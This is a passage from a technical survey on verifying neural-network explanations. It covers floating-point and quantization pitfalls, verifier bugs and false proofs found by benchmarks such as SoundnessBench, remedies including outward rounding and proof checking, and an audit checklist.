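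Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, including the DeepPoly verifier that Wu and colleagues had used to compute explanations, on these networks in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depends on precision. They also missed the hardest of three backdoors that depend on order, though that one did not activate in any of the eight environments tried. An older network, by Zombori and colleagues, exploits rounding inside the verifier. It fooled three of the configurations, all of which rely on numerical optimisation.

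### Quantization and preprocessing

Developers often *quantize* a network before deploying it, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. A proof for the original weights does not cover the quantized network. For example, rounding the weight 0.6 in the three-input network to the nearest multiple of 1/8 gives 0.625. The margin at (1, 1, −0.8) is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the claim about {x1, x2} fails even in exact arithmetic. Verifying the quantized network directly would avoid this problem, and Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as one way to eliminate floating-point errors.

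Preprocessing can change the meaning of the region. Suppose a program subtracts the average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by 0.25. A radius of 0.05 on the model's inputs is then only 0.0125 in actual brightness. Resizing may mix several pixels of the photograph into each model input, so fixing that input is not the same as fixing any one of those pixels. Rescaling and simple resizing are weighted sums, so a verifier can treat them as an extra first layer and prove the claim for the raw image.

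### False proofs from verifiers

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. These are hard to notice because, when nobody finds a counterexample to a reported proof, the search may simply have been too weak. In the 2023 neural network verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

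In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built tests with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but resist attack everywhere else. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Any reported proof of robustness for a region containing one of these counterexamples must be false.

Three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, reported false proofs. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported all nine regions robust in one of their two modes. Both computed their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which handled some average-pooling layers incorrectly. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause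 of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown.

The competition has since adopted the benchmark. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in the benchmark had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid errors by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also includes provable instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports one incorrect result for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances in the main track. CORA, which Bassan and colleagues used for their explanations, also had one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT had 94. Five of the 13 tools had none. These counts include reported violations without a valid counterexample, so not every error is a false proof.

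Even a counterexample can be in doubt. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the claim only within a numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the stated conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software version. If the output breaks the claim only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in these borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

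### Remedies and their costs

With *outward rounding*, a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the bounds contain the exact value. They also contain the running program's value if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations, but Szász and colleagues prove that they may not contain it otherwise. For example, a verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision needs no rounding, so both bounds are 2. A program that adds the same numbers in the order 1 + 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gets 0.

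Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Developers can instead force the program to use the same order every time, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this reduces performance and takes considerable engineering work. Outward rounding can also make the bounds too loose to use. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that allows for rounding, in single precision on five image models. It certified almost nothing on four of them.

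Another remedy is to require a minimum margin. Let D be a bound on how far the running program's margin can fall below the exact margin anywhere in the region. If the verifier proves that the exact margin is above D whenever the features in S keep their values, then the program's margin is positive at those inputs, so S is sufficient for the program.

In the single-precision example, D is just over 0.5, because the two ReLU terms should contribute at most 0.5 and the program never computes less than 0 for them. The requirement rules out {x1, x2}, whose lowest exact margin is 0.02. It still allows {x3}, whose lowest margin is 0.6, but the verifier must now prove a lower bound above 0.5 instead of 0. D has to be a proved bound. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments to a verifier's parameters cannot fix the problem.

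Murray's own certifier adds a proved allowance of this kind. This takes milliseconds per input and causes little loss on the models he tested, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements from a high-precision run of the network recovered most of the loss. His theory requires activation functions that floating point computes exactly, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid networks, including the ones that Bassan and colleagues explained on MNIST and GTSRB.

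To guard against bugs in the verifier, one can have it write out a proof for a much simpler program to check. For {x3} on the three-input network, the proof could be the earlier split at x1 + x2 = 0.5, with a lower bound on the margin for each case. The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each bound holds, regardless of how the verifier chose the cases. An explanation needs a proof only for its final set of features, because mistakes made during the search do not matter if that set is sufficient. The proof can be very long, since a verifier that splits a region into a million cases has to justify every one. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing proof-producing tools work only with a particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

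Developers can go further and verify the explanation program itself in a proof assistant, software in which a small trusted core checks every step of a proof. Marques-Silva argues that trustworthy explanation requires certified results as well as rigorous definitions. Researchers have verified an explainer this way for monotonic classifiers, whose classes are ordered so that raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. These models are easier to explain because testing whether fixing a set of features determines the class takes only two runs, one with every free feature at its lowest value and one with every free feature at its highest. If both runs give the same class, every input in between gets that class too.

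Neural networks have no such shortcut, and Urban and Miné note that proof assistants require a lot of human time. Murray checked his theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program that nobody has verified. His work applies to explanations in one special case, because proving that a prediction is robust is the same as proving that the empty set of features is sufficient for it.

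### An audit in order

Someone who has to approve an explanation can work through these steps:

1. Identify the model. Obtain the exact file in use, with its quantization and preprocessing, and confirm that the verifier analysed the same thing.
2. Write down the claim, including the fixed features and their values, the predicted class, the treatment of ties, and whether the explanation is supposed to be minimal.
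3. State the region in the units of the raw input, along with any constraints that exclude inputs.
4. Record the arithmetic, including the precision, hardware, software versions and batch sizes in use. Look for a proved bound D on the rounding error. Without one, the guarantee covers only the idealised model, and the explanation should include that limitation.
5. Test the verifier on small networks with known answers and the same types of layer. If a second verifier is available, check that it does not use the same library to compute bounds.
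6. List the queries that ended in "unknown" or a timeout. Confirm that the search kept those features fixed, and report them separately from features with a real counterexample.
7. Prove the final set again in a single query, with all the other features free and the lower bound above D.
8. Attack the claim on the deployed system. Hold the listed features fixed and search for an input that changes the prediction, starting where the lower bound is smallest. Repeat the search for each hardware setup and batch size.

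In the rounding example, the last step would reveal the problem in one run. With x1 and x2 fixed, the margin in exact arithmetic is lowest at x3 = −0.8, and the single-precision program gives the wrong class at that point.

A confirmed counterexample refutes the claim for the setup that produced it, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the claim holds. Attacks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find the hidden counterexamples in *SoundnessBench*, even though the networks had at most 75 inputs. The attack is still worth running because it is the only step that tests the deployed program directly.

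### What people infer from an explanation

Readers can also infer more from a sufficient explanation than its proof supports. "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" (2018) found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely with anchor rules than with linear explanations. The precision of those rules was estimated rather than proved, so the study does not show how people interpret a guarantee.

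A direct test would be to give people a proved explanation and ask what follows from it. They might conclude that the prediction is correct, that the unlisted features play no part in it, or that it would stay the same under changes larger than ε. None of these conclusions follows, even if the explanation passes every step of the audit.
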